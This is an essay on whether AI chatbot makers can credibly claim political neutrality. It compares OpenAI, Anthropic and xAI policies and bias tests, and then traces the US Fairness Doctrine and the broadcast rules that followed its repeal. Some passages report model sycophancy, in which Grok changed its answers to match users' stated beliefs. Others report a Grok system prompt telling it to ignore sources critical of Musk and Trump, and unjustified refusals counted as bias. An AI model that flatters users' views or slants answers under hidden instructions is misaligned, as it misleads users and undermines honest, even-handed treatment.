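# Can AI developers credibly claim that their models are politically neutral?

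## What a claim of political neutrality says

Companies that make AI chatbots commonly say that their products take no side in politics. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to reply to what users type. People ask chatbots what a party stands for, whether a tax is fair, and how to argue for or against a law. A company that calls its model neutral is claiming viewpoint neutrality, meaning that the model does not favour one contested political or moral view over another. Since December 2025, the US government has required the language models it buys to be neutral, so the claim also has legal weight.

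The companies make the claim under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Vice President JD Vance warns that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) responds that Vance may be exempting the one builder whom critics have already caught doing this.

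### Three different promises

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes the broadest claim. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." In its Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. By default, they should present the main views on a moral question such as euthanasia without taking a stance. Each view should get attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These are separate criteria, since a popular view can rest on poor evidence.

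Some questions fall outside this neutrality. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should answer that slavery is wrong. "In any direction" therefore means in any direction within a range of reasonable disagreement, and OpenAI decides what falls within that range. OpenAI also does not consider silence neutral, and calls a refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda".

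Anthropic promises something narrower. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's aim as even-handedness, meaning that Claude should treat opposing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Nobody can tell from a single answer whether Claude has met that standard, because the answer has to be compared with what someone on the other side would have received. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character and conduct, adds the aim that people across the political spectrum should "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" is needed because a model could earn the same reputation by flattering everybody.

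xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, puts truth first. The company calls its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking" in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In 2025 it published a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes, which told Grok to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", in the wording quoted in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

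Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. A truth-seeker who concludes that one party is right should say so, while a neutral speaker should hold back. Fox News described how several chatbots answered the same contested question. Grok said "yes", ChatGPT said "no", and Claude and Google's Gemini both said the matter was too nuanced for either. Katie Miller, a podcast host and former Trump administration adviser, praised Grok's reply as truth-seeking. A flat "yes" is a good answer by that standard if it is correct, but it still isn't balanced.

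### Four meanings of neutrality

"Neutrality" can mean at least four things. Neutrality of intention means nobody favoured a side on purpose. Neutrality of treatment means the model handles similar requests the same way, whichever side they come from. Neutrality of position means its answers fall at neither end of the political spectrum, and neutrality of effect means they do not, on the whole, move users towards one side.

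For example, people disagree about whether voters should have to show photo identification at the polling station. Supporters argue that the rule stops people from voting in someone else's name and increases public confidence in the count. Opponents reply that such impersonation is rare, and that some eligible citizens have no suitable document and would be unable to vote.

A model might tell everyone who asks that the rule is a bad idea, even though nobody at the company wanted it to, because its training text happened to lean that way. Such a model is neutral in intention. It may well be neutral in treatment too, if it gives supporters and opponents the same reply and writes an equally good speech for either side on request. But it is not neutral in position, because it takes a side on the rule.

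Something like this split appears in real models. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two of them whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate in each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Yet an earlier Grok had scored 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handed treatment. The versions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results are compatible because a model can serve both sides equally well on request and still favor one when a user forces a choice.

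Suppose the company notices the lean on photo identification and trains it away. The answers move to the middle because employees decided to make them friendlier to one side than before. If neutrality of intention meant making no political decisions, this correction would violate it. It must therefore mean only that nobody acts in order to help a side, which outsiders can hardly observe. OpenAI makes this kind of promise in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". A lean that came from the training text would not break that promise.

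A model can also fail at neutral treatment by giving one side better help than the other. If two users ask for persuasive essays, one for the photo rule and one against it, each essay should be one-sided because that is what the user requested. Unequal treatment would be visible only by comparing the two essays. Anthropic's example is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

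Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants. A sycophantic model would tell both supporters and opponents of the photo rule that they are right. Its average position across all users would be in the centre, but no user would have had a neutral answer. xAI tests for sycophancy by adding contrasting beliefs to the same opening question (its example is about UFOs). Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs.

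A model's political position also depends on which country's politics it is measured against. A rule that divides the two American parties may be uncontroversial elsewhere. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study, led by Chalmers University of Technology, that compared some 148,000 texts from six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties on 107 issues. The models mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics, though Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts stood out as neutral and balanced. Convovo's result for a GPT model looks very different, probably because the Swedish study set ordinary writing tasks, which allow balanced answers, while Convovo's prompt ruled them out.

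Finally, a model might answer a question about photo identification by presenting both cases fairly, at equal length and without a verdict. That answer is neutral in intention, treatment and position. But if most readers already knew the argument about fraud and had never thought about citizens without documents, the answer will, on average, move them towards the opponents' side, so it is not neutral in effect. To detect this, a tester would need to survey people before and after they read the answer, along with a comparison group who read something else. The bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 score features of the text and do not measure changes in readers' views.

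OpenAI and Anthropic both word their promises to leave room for some influence. OpenAI wants its model to support users without "attempting" to influence their conclusions, and Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly" alter political views. A strict promise not to affect users' views would be an odd thing to want, because accurate information influences people. If the records show that voter impersonation is rare, an answer that reports this helps one side. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, some studies have found that models that focus on factual accuracy can look biased when the facts on a contested issue favor one side. Philosophers dispute whether any answer could be neutral in every sense at once.

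### How values enter a model

Political leanings can enter a model at several points, some of which the developer controls better than others. The earliest is the training text, because a model learns to continue text as its sources would and picks up their assumptions. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers from Grok, Musk said that it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral.

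Developers then train the model further on feedback. Human raters or another language model score its replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. xAI uses a model to judge how serious an undesirable behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly. Anthropic rewards replies that better match a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", which is a form of neutrality of position. Whoever chooses the raters, instructs the scoring model or writes the traits decides what counts as a fair answer.

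Written specifications such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution state those decisions openly. They describe a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully meet it. Training may lag behind revisions to the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that behaves well in training may generalize badly to new ones.

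The system prompt comes last and is the quickest to change, since a developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of xAI's prompts and found that xAI's changes had favoured conservative talking points.

Other companies can also write system prompts when they rent the model through a developer interface, or API, to build their own products. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, and it concedes that the person chatting may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise exempts API customers from its standards of even-handedness. Because users can also adjust ChatGPT themselves, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) refers to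 objectivity "by default". A developer's claim of neutrality therefore covers the default behaviour of its own app and may not hold for the same model in another company's product.

### What would make the claim credible

A claim of neutrality can be true without giving anyone a reason to believe it. To make the claim credible to people who distrust it, the company should state what would count as a breach, and people outside the company should be able to test for breaches and remedy them.

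A stated breach means that the developer says in advance what would count as breaking the promise. "No political bias in any direction" does not do this by itself, but OpenAI also lists five behaviours that it scores as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing political questions without good reason. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company measures behaviours and never defines bias. For this purpose, that matters less than the gaps in the test's coverage, because a critic can check a behaviour. OpenAI began with US English and left out answers that rely on web search, so the test would not detect a slanted choice of news sources. A critic has even less to check in a claim of "truth-seeking". SpaceXAI's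 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has sections on coding, engineering design, cybersecurity and sycophancy, but none on political bias.

An outside test lets people who do not work for the developer look for breaches themselves. Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, as the Washington Post did for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Its results suggested leanings that "can conflict with promises made by the companies". Developers can make such tests easier by publishing their materials. Anthropic released its test questions and scoring instructions. xAI published its system prompts, and in February 2025 users found an instruction in them to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a new employee and said the system was working as it should (Fortune,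 2025).

An outside remedy means that someone other than the developer claiming neutrality can establish a breach and have it corrected. The removal of xAI's instruction met that standard only up to a point, because xAI itself decided that the instruction was a breach, explained how it had been added, and chose to remove it. If the company had defended the instruction, users could only have complained.

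Good public tests could make this last condition unnecessary if everyone agreed on what they showed, since a company that did badly would lose customers or reputation. But people disagree about what tests of political bias show, and Anthropic itself writes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". When Convovo published its voting results, OpenAI answered that the researchers had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the consumer apps did decline to pick a candidate. According to a Ukrainian account, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), Parikh then reported that simple rewording got the apps to give much the same recommendations. Either side may be right, and no one is in a position to settle the dispute.

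### Why broadcasting is the nearest precedent

Broadcasters have had such referees for more than seventy years. Regulators have held radio and television companies to duties of fairness or impartiality, on the ground that a few companies were speaking to a very large public about politics. AI developers are in a similar position, but the evidence about their neutrality is different. Everyone receives the same broadcast, and a regulator who gets a complaint can replay it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, which varies with the wording of the question, anything the user has revealed about their own views, and chance. Usually only the user and the company see that answer.

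One slanted reply about photo identification therefore proves little about a model. Testers have to sample many answers and measure how often they are slanted, whereas a broadcast regulator needs only a recording. But unlike with a newsreader, testers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, change only the politics of the person asking, and compare the answers.

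## The US Fairness Doctrine and its repeal, 1949 to 1987

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine prohibited American radio and television stations from covering public controversies one-sidedly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, wrote the rule, decided complaints, and could refuse to renew the licence of a station that broke it. Broadcasters therefore had an outside body to judge their fairness, which AI developers lack. The FCC abolished the doctrine because it had come to believe that stations were avoiding political subjects to avoid complaints.

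### Origins of the rule

Before 1927, American stations chose their own frequencies and often interfered with one another's signals. Congress then created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations and assign frequencies in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but did not define the phrase. By 1929 the commission had decided that the public interest required fair competition between opposing views. The FCC inherited this idea when it replaced the commission in 1934.

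The FCC's early policy was stricter than the later doctrine. WAAB, a Massachusetts station, belonged to a network that often criticised President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and Mayflower Broadcasting applied to take over the station's licence. The network kept the licence by promising to stop editorialising, as Samples and Matzko (2020) recount in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*. In its 1941 Mayflower decision, the FCC barred owners from using their stations to promote their own opinions. James Fly, the FCC's chairman, wrote that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". Owners responded by avoiding editorials, and in 1949 the FCC allowed them again, provided that the station also aired other views.

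The 1949 policy required stations to devote time to controversial issues of public importance (the duty to cover) and to give contrasting views on the issues they discussed a reasonable opportunity to be heard (the duty to balance). Stations did not have to give each view equal minutes. A separate "equal time" law required roughly equal time, but only for election candidates. Stations also did not have to balance each programme, so they could run a one-sided documentary if the other side appeared elsewhere in their schedule. After a 1963 ruling about a station in Cullman, Alabama, a station that sold time to one side also had to carry the other side free if nobody would pay for the reply.

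In 1967 the FCC added more precise rules for personal attacks and political editorials. If a speaker attacked the honesty or character of an identified person during a discussion of a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape, and offer time to respond. If the station endorsed or opposed a candidate, it had 24 hours to make a similar offer to the candidates it had not favoured. Ordinary newscasts were exempt from the personal attack rule. The general doctrine let the broadcaster choose who would speak for the other side, but under the 1967 rules the people affected could respond themselves, and candidates could send a spokesman instead.

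### How a complaint worked

Any viewer or listener could complain, and so could organisations. The complainants included pressure groups, a mayor of Milwaukee, and the Central Intelligence Agency, which lost a case against the television network ABC. Judge Tamm (1979) described the procedure in *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission*. Complainants had to approach the station first. If its answer did not satisfy them, they could write to the FCC, which wanted five facts:

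- the station involved
- the particular controversial issue
- the date and time of the programme
- the grounds for believing that the station had presented only one side
- whether the station had aired, or planned to air, contrasting views

The last two could be difficult to supply, because a complainant would have to know a lot about the rest of the station's schedule.

The FCC contacted the station only if these facts, if left unanswered, would prove a breach. In fiscal year 1973, it received about 2,400 complaints and asked for a response in 94 cases, or 4%. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) gives a broader count for 1984, of 6,787 complaints and inquiries from the public.

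A station that had to respond would defend its choice of issues, views, speakers, format and airtime. The FCC asked whether those choices were reasonable and made in good faith, which in theory gave editors wide discretion. In practice, checking the choices was laborious. James McKinney, the head of the responsible FCC bureau, told the commissioners that his staff went through tapes with stopwatches, counting the seconds given to each side. They also had to decide what the words meant, such as whether an advertisement supported nuclear power or something related to it.

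If the station lost, the FCC usually told it to broadcast more of the neglected side. The gravest sanction, refusing to renew a licence, was rare. The FCC cited only one station, WXUR in Pennsylvania, that had lost its licence partly for unbalanced coverage. It also counted only one successful complaint that a station had failed to cover an issue at all, brought by Representative Patsy Mink in the 1970s. Almost all its other corrective orders enforced the duty to balance coverage.

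Some cases took many months to resolve even when the station had done nothing wrong. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC cleared it after 20 months. By then, the station had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of its managers' and journalists' time. By comparison, Spokane's three television stations made a combined profit of about $494,000 in 1972.

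Leventhal's *National Broadcasting Company Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* describes a dispute over NBC's 1972 documentary on abuses in private pension plans. On the day in May 1973 when the documentary received a Peabody Award, the FCC's staff told NBC that the programme had violated the doctrine. An appeals court reversed that decision, but further proceedings followed until new pension legislation made the dispute moot. NBC's defence took four years and cost about $100,000.

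The procedure could not easily handle a complaint about general slant. The American Security Council Education Foundation went through every *CBS Evening News* broadcast of 1972 and sorted the sentences in relevant reports by their position on national security. It judged that 62% presented the threat to the United States as less serious than the government believed, and under 4% presented it as more serious. The FCC dismissed the complaint, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal six to three. Judge Tamm reasoned that "national security" combined arms treaties, the Vietnam War, amnesty for draft evaders and relations with China, and that a view on one neither supported nor contradicted a view on another. The FCC could not have told CBS what to add to restore the balance.

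The same objection applies to measuring a chatbot's average slant across many topics. The slant may still be real, and CBS may well have leaned the way the foundation said, although sorting sentences into three categories is a crude way to find out. But a regulator that has to order a specific correction needs evidence about specific issues.

### *Red Lion* and the scarcity of frequencies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, so Congress could not have imposed the Fairness Doctrine on newspapers. Broadcasters argued that the amendment protected them from it too, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

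The case began with a 15-minute broadcast in November 1964 on WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station. The Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis said, among other things, that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to let him respond. The station's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the FCC had treated the truth of the attack as immaterial. The FCC only had to establish that an attack had taken place, and could leave listeners to judge between Hargis and Cook.

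The Court based its argument on the limited number of broadcast frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away, or nobody will hear anything. Those who receive a licence have no better constitutional claim to it than those who don't, so the government may attach conditions to it and require the licensee to act as a proxy for those turned away. The government could even have divided each frequency among several users by the hour or the day, and requiring a station to give up a little time for a reply was a milder form of sharing. In the Court's view, the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount", above those of broadcasters.

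Broadcasters replied that frequencies were no longer scarce. The Court cited 1968 FCC figures showing that stations or applicants had taken up all 40 commercial VHF television channels, the most desirable kind, in the ten largest markets. Broadcasters also warned that stations would drop controversial subjects rather than give free time to their opponents. The justices called this danger "at best speculative", but said they would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage. They also declined to approve everything the FCC might do under the doctrine, writing that government censorship of a programme or imposition of an official view would raise more serious questions.

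### Does the scarcity argument apply to AI?

The physical form of the scarcity argument does not apply to chatbots. Two stations on the same frequency ruin each other's signal, but any number of chatbots can operate at once without interfering. Matzko (2022) makes the same point about the internet in general in *Obama Is Wrong about the Fairness Doctrine*.

Another passage in *Red Lion* seems more applicable to AI developers, but only in part. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that established stations had advantages over newcomers, such as experience and the habits of their audience, even where a frequency was free. The leading AI developers have similar advantages in expertise, computing power and existing users. But the Court's point was that broadcasters owed their position to the government, which had chosen them over their competitors, whereas the leading AI developers mostly owe theirs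 to private investment and their own research.

The best remaining version of the scarcity argument is economic. Building a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so a large public depends on a small number of sources. The Court explicitly left an argument from economic scarcity undecided in a footnote to *Red Lion*. The argument has some force as a description, because many outlets can depend on a few suppliers. *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 9,449 broadcast stations. Yet most commercial television stations were affiliated with one of three networks, which supplied about two-thirds of their affiliates' programmes. Many AI products likewise run on models from a few developers.

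Economic scarcity has a poor record as a legal argument. *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. The law's defenders argued that newspaper ownership had become highly concentrated and that starting a competitor was nearly impossible. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down, partly because editors might avoid controversy so as not to have to print replies. The Court's reasoning in *Red Lion* therefore seems to depend on the government having handed out the frequencies, and a market with few competitors is probably not enough to justify a similar rule.

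The remedy in *Red Lion* would also be an odd fit for AI. Cook needed time on WGCB because he could not otherwise reach its listeners. A chatbot has no broadcast schedule to share, and it can usually argue for any side a user asks about, but it cannot supply the opponent in person. The Court quoted John Stuart Mill's advice that people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them", since a teacher's summary of the other side does not do it justice. Mill's objection also applies to a chatbot that sets out both sides of a dispute, even if its summary is balanced.

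A state that wants neutral AI therefore needs another legal basis, such as its freedom to choose what it buys. The US government has relied on that freedom since 2025.

### Political use under Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon

The president appoints the FCC's commissioners with the Senate's approval. This gave each administration some influence over the agency that enforced the doctrine, and several tried to use the doctrine against their critics.

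In 1963, conservative radio hosts were campaigning against a nuclear test ban treaty that President John F. Kennedy supported. Kennedy told his new FCC chairman, William Henry, "It is important that stations be kept fair." According to Samples and Matzko, the White House secretly organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which demanded airtime to respond and threatened to file complaints. One of those demands led to the 1963 ruling on free replies, after the station in Cullman offered the committee a slot only if it paid.

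During the 1964 election, the Democratic National Committee used the same method against programmes that supported Goldwater. In the final weeks, it obtained some 1,700 free broadcasts for President Lyndon Johnson's campaign. The FCC later quoted an official who had reportedly described a "massive strategy" to "challenge and harass the right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

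President Richard Nixon's staff targeted the television networks, whose coverage of the Vietnam War they thought was hostile. In one month of 1969, Nixon asked for action on coverage he considered unfair 21 times. His aide Jeb Magruder thought this approach was scattershot and proposed having the FCC monitor broadcasts and make official complaints. Another aide, Charles Colson, met the heads of the networks and reported that they were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". In 1972 the White House proposed holding local stations responsible at licence renewal for bias in the network news they carried. It dropped the idea after an outcry in the press.

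The evidence is clearer on what officials intended than on what they achieved, because they wrote down much of what they intended. Stations gave away airtime in 1964, and Samples and Matzko argue that the pressure made hundreds of them drop conservative programmes. But stations drop programmes for many reasons, and executives can be polite to a president's aide without changing the news. CBS told Colson that every administration had asked for better coverage. Matzko's article appears on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and both histories argue against regulating online speech in similar ways. Their conclusions therefore call for some caution, although the White House memoranda are damaging regardless of who quotes them.

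One argument from the doctrine's defenders was that a president could intimidate broadcasters without it, through licence renewals or tax audits. The history partly supports this, since Samples and Matzko report that the Kennedy administration also singled out conservative broadcasters for tax audits. The FCC replied that other means of intimidation did not justify providing this one.

Defenders could also point out that the doctrine helped people across the political spectrum. Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* cites examples from an article by the media scholar Victor Pickard. Civil rights activists used the doctrine against WLBT, a segregationist television station in Jackson, Mississippi, which eventually lost its licence. Other campaigners obtained airtime for anti-smoking advertisements. On the right, Phyllis Schlafly used it to get coverage for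 her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, and the National Rifle Association and Accuracy in Media, the group behind the complaint about NBC's pensions documentary, supported it well into the 1980s.

The United Church of Christ, which had led the case against WLBT, told the FCC that broadcasters with odious racial and religious views had gained too much influence in the 1960s, and that if the doctrine had moderated them, it had served its purpose. The FCC answered that using the doctrine to suppress any viewpoint, however abhorrent, defeated its purpose. They disagreed partly about what fairness was for. A duty to air contrasting views is neutral as written, but it most affects the stations with the strongest opinions, and at any given time most of those stations may be on the same political side.

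### The chilling effect

In 1985 the FCC published the results of a long inquiry into its own rule. It mainly argued that the doctrine had a chilling effect, meaning it led stations to avoid speech that the law allowed.

The mechanism depended on the two duties being unequal. A station could satisfy the duty to cover with a small amount of programming, and the FCC hardly ever enforced that duty. The duty to balance applied whenever the station covered a controversial issue, even one it had no obligation to cover. Each extra programme on such an issue therefore risked complaints, legal fees and free airtime for opponents. Avoiding the issue carried almost no risk, so a cautious manager would broadcast only the minimum coverage required.

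The same incentive would arise under a neutrality rule for chatbots that, unlike OpenAI's own bias test, punished slanted answers but tolerated unjustified refusals.

The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade body, gave the FCC 45 examples. In one, a radio station in Southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because it feared the cost of defending a complaint. Other evidence came from individual companies and journalists. A television station in Houston interviewed a former official about police pay but refused to air his remarks on firefighters' pay, in case they created a further obligation. The Meredith Corporation, which owned several stations, said one of them had turned down a paid programme on the nuclear arms race.

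The commissioners also cited WXUR, the station that had lost its licence. The court recorded in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* that some fifteen community groups had opposed the station's transfer to its owner, a religious seminary. The FCC's own hearing examiner thought it almost inconceivable that any station could have broadcast more varied opinions. The commissioners in 1970 nevertheless found WXUR too hostile to opposing speakers and refused to renew its licence. Philadelphia lost a station that broadcast political argument for much of the day, while stations that seldom mentioned politics kept their licences.

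Supporters of the doctrine, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Media Access Project, objected that the broadcasters' statements were self-serving, that 45 examples were very few for an industry of that size, and that many managers had misunderstood rules that would not have applied to them. They also asked why anyone should fear a regulator that followed up so few complaints. The FCC responded that broadcasters were not lawyers, and that fear of breaking the rules silenced stations just as effectively when it was mistaken. It added that the examples were less self-serving than they looked, because admitting timidity could damage a journalist's reputation.

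The critics were right to question the broadcasters' testimony, since the industry wanted the rule gone, but some of the better evidence came from organisations that wanted to keep the doctrine. The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass manufacturers both complained that stations refused their advertisements on ballot measures for fear of having to give the other side free time. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners use the doctrine, described how supporters of a bottle-deposit law had written to all 500 stations in California. They asked for two free advertisements for every one that the law's industry opponents bought, and urged stations to avoid having to give free time by selling those opponents none. Fewer than a third of the stations sold them any.

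This is persuasive on paid political advertising but weaker on news and discussion, where stations had other reasons to be bland, such as nervous sponsors. A 1982 survey found that only 45% of responding stations had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years. Every station was subject to the doctrine, so nobody knew how many would have done so without it. The nearest comparison was with the press. The oil company Mobil, another supporter of the doctrine, said newspapers had been willing to sell it space for its opinions when broadcasters refused to sell it time.

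The FCC also argued that scarcity had faded. The number of radio stations had risen from 2,564 in 1949 to 9,766 in 1985, and the number of television stations from 51 to 1,208. Among households with a television, 59% could receive at least five stations in 1964 and 96% could in 1984, even without cable. But the three networks still had 76% of the audience, so the choice of news was narrower than the station counts suggest.

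The FCC had looked at the same question in 1974 and found "no credible evidence" of a chilling effect. Its change of mind was partly due to new testimony and probably also to new commissioners. Mark Fowler, the chairman in 1985, had published an article three years earlier arguing that broadcasting should be left to the market.

### Repeal

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine harmed the public, but left it in force because the commissioners were unsure whether they had the power to repeal it. Congress had mentioned the duty to air conflicting views in a 1959 amendment to the law on candidates' airtime, which might have made the doctrine a statute that only Congress could repeal. A federal appeals court decided in 1986 that the amendment had not done so, which left the FCC free to act.

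The FCC already had a suitable case. In 1984 it had ruled against Meredith's television station in Syracuse, New York, for running advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant without sufficiently covering the opposing view. The Syracuse Peace Council, a local antiwar group, had brought the complaint. Meredith replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional. The FCC declined to rule on that defence, although it had just described the doctrine's constitutionality as suspect in a published report. In January 1987, in *Meredith Corp. v. FCC*, the appeals court held that the agency could not enforce the doctrine against the company while ignoring its constitutional defence, and sent the case back.

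Supporters in Congress now tried to write the doctrine into law. Both houses passed a bill, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it in June 1987, arguing that government supervision of broadcasters' speech was incompatible with the First Amendment. The sponsors lacked the votes to override him. On 4 August 1987, the FCC decided the Syracuse Peace Council case in Meredith's favour and abolished the doctrine. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 as a reasonable judgement about the public interest, without deciding whether the doctrine was unconstitutional. The personal attack and political editorial rules survived until 2000, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

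### What changed after repeal

The FCC had predicted that stations would discuss public issues more without the doctrine. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in a 1997 article by comparing the formats of radio stations before and after repeal. News, talk and other informational formats made up less than a tenth of AM stations in 1987 and more than a quarter by 1995. Their share also grew on FM, though much less. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine did have a chilling effect.

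The timing fits their explanation, but radio was changing in other ways too. FM has better sound, and by 1985 it had more stations than AM. As listeners went to FM for music, AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and talk was an obvious choice. Satellites had also made it cheap to send one host's show to hundreds of stations. The repeal applied equally to AM and FM, so it cannot by itself explain why talk grew so much faster on AM.

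Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in 1988, a year after the repeal, and many people credit or blame the FCC for what followed. Revolutions in Communication reports that former FCC members have said the end of the doctrine opened the door to more partisan media. Under the doctrine, a station could still have carried Limbaugh's show if it put other views elsewhere in its schedule, but the show would have been more expensive and risky to carry, particularly for a small station that wanted to broadcast conservative talk all day.

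Partisan radio had also flourished under the doctrine. In the early 1960s about a dozen right-wing broadcasters reached audiences across the country, and Samples and Matzko date the first serious attempt at enforcement to 1963. How free stations felt to be partisan seems to have depended on how actively people used the rule, as well as on whether it existed.

The format figures do not measure what individual listeners heard. If a city gained three talk stations after repeal, all with conservative hosts, Hazlett and Sosa would count three more informational stations. Political speech would have increased, as the FCC had hoped, but a listener who stayed with one station might hear fewer opposing views than before.

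## US broadcast rules that survived the repeal

After abolishing the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, the FCC still had two ways to police political broadcasting. The equal time rule, which Congress wrote, lets election candidates claim airtime when a station has given some to an opponent. The news distortion policy, which the FCC devised itself, forbids stations from deliberately falsifying the news. In 2025 and 2026 the FCC, led by President Donald Trump's chosen chairman, Brendan Carr, invoked both against programmes Trump disliked. The FCC has not found that any of these programmes broke either rule, but the networks changed what they broadcast.

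### Counting appearances

The equal time rule applies when a candidate appears on air, which anyone can check without judging what the candidate said. If a station gives airtime to one legally qualified candidate, it must offer an equal opportunity to the others running for the same office. According to FCC guidance (2026), this means comparable time and placement, though the minutes need not match exactly. The station records any free airtime in a public file, where rivals can find it and ask for the same.

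In 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of news events, and documentaries in which a candidate appears only incidentally from the equal-time rule. Congress wanted more campaign coverage, but the exemptions apply only to "bona fide" (genuine) news. For an interview programme, the FCC asks whether it is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose guests for their newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate. The last question is much harder, because the FCC has to decide why the producers invited a guest.

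In 1960 the FCC refused the exemption to *The Tonight Show*, then hosted by Jack Paar. In 2006 FCC staff granted it to Jay Leno's version of the show, after Phil Angelides's campaign to unseat Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger complained about 11 Californian stations. Other talk shows came to assume that their interviews were exempt too.

### Proving deliberate distortion

The news distortion policy concerns the content of a report. The FCC first applied it in 1969, to the CBS documentary *Hunger in America*, which showed a baby and said it was dying of starvation. The baby had died of causes related to premature birth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest* recounts that the FCC delayed renewing CBS licences while it investigated. The FCC took no further action because it was looking for deliberate slanting, and the mistake seemed to have come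 from the crew's conversations with hospital staff.

The FCC's *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) sets out the test that developed from such cases. The distortion must be deliberate and concern a significant event. The station's owner or management must have taken part or acquiesced. The complainant also needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a manager's written instructions, unused footage or proof of a bribe.

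Because the FCC required outside evidence, it stayed out of most arguments about bias. It could look for an order to fake a story without deciding whether the story was fair. In the 1969 case, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) reminded the Senate, the FCC wrote that it "is not the national arbiter of the truth". Critics of the policy count only one violation in the past four decades.

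A rule that counts appearances is easier to apply impartially than a rule about content, but it misses a lot of slant. A host could flatter one candidate and ridicule another for ten minutes each, and the station would have complied. A rule about content can address that slant only if someone has the authority to decide what counts as slant.

### The *60 Minutes* interview

In October 2024 the CBS news programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Vice President Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. The Center for American Rights, a public interest law firm, complained to the FCC that CBS had edited the interview so heavily that viewers could not tell how Harris had answered a question on national security, and asked it to make CBS release the full transcript. FCC staff rejected the complaint because it contained no evidence of deliberate falsification.

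The FCC revived the complaint within days of Trump's return to office in January 2025 and invited public comment in February. Carr said that releasing the transcript and video would serve the public interest. Both became public, so the complainant got what it had asked for without a ruling in its favor.

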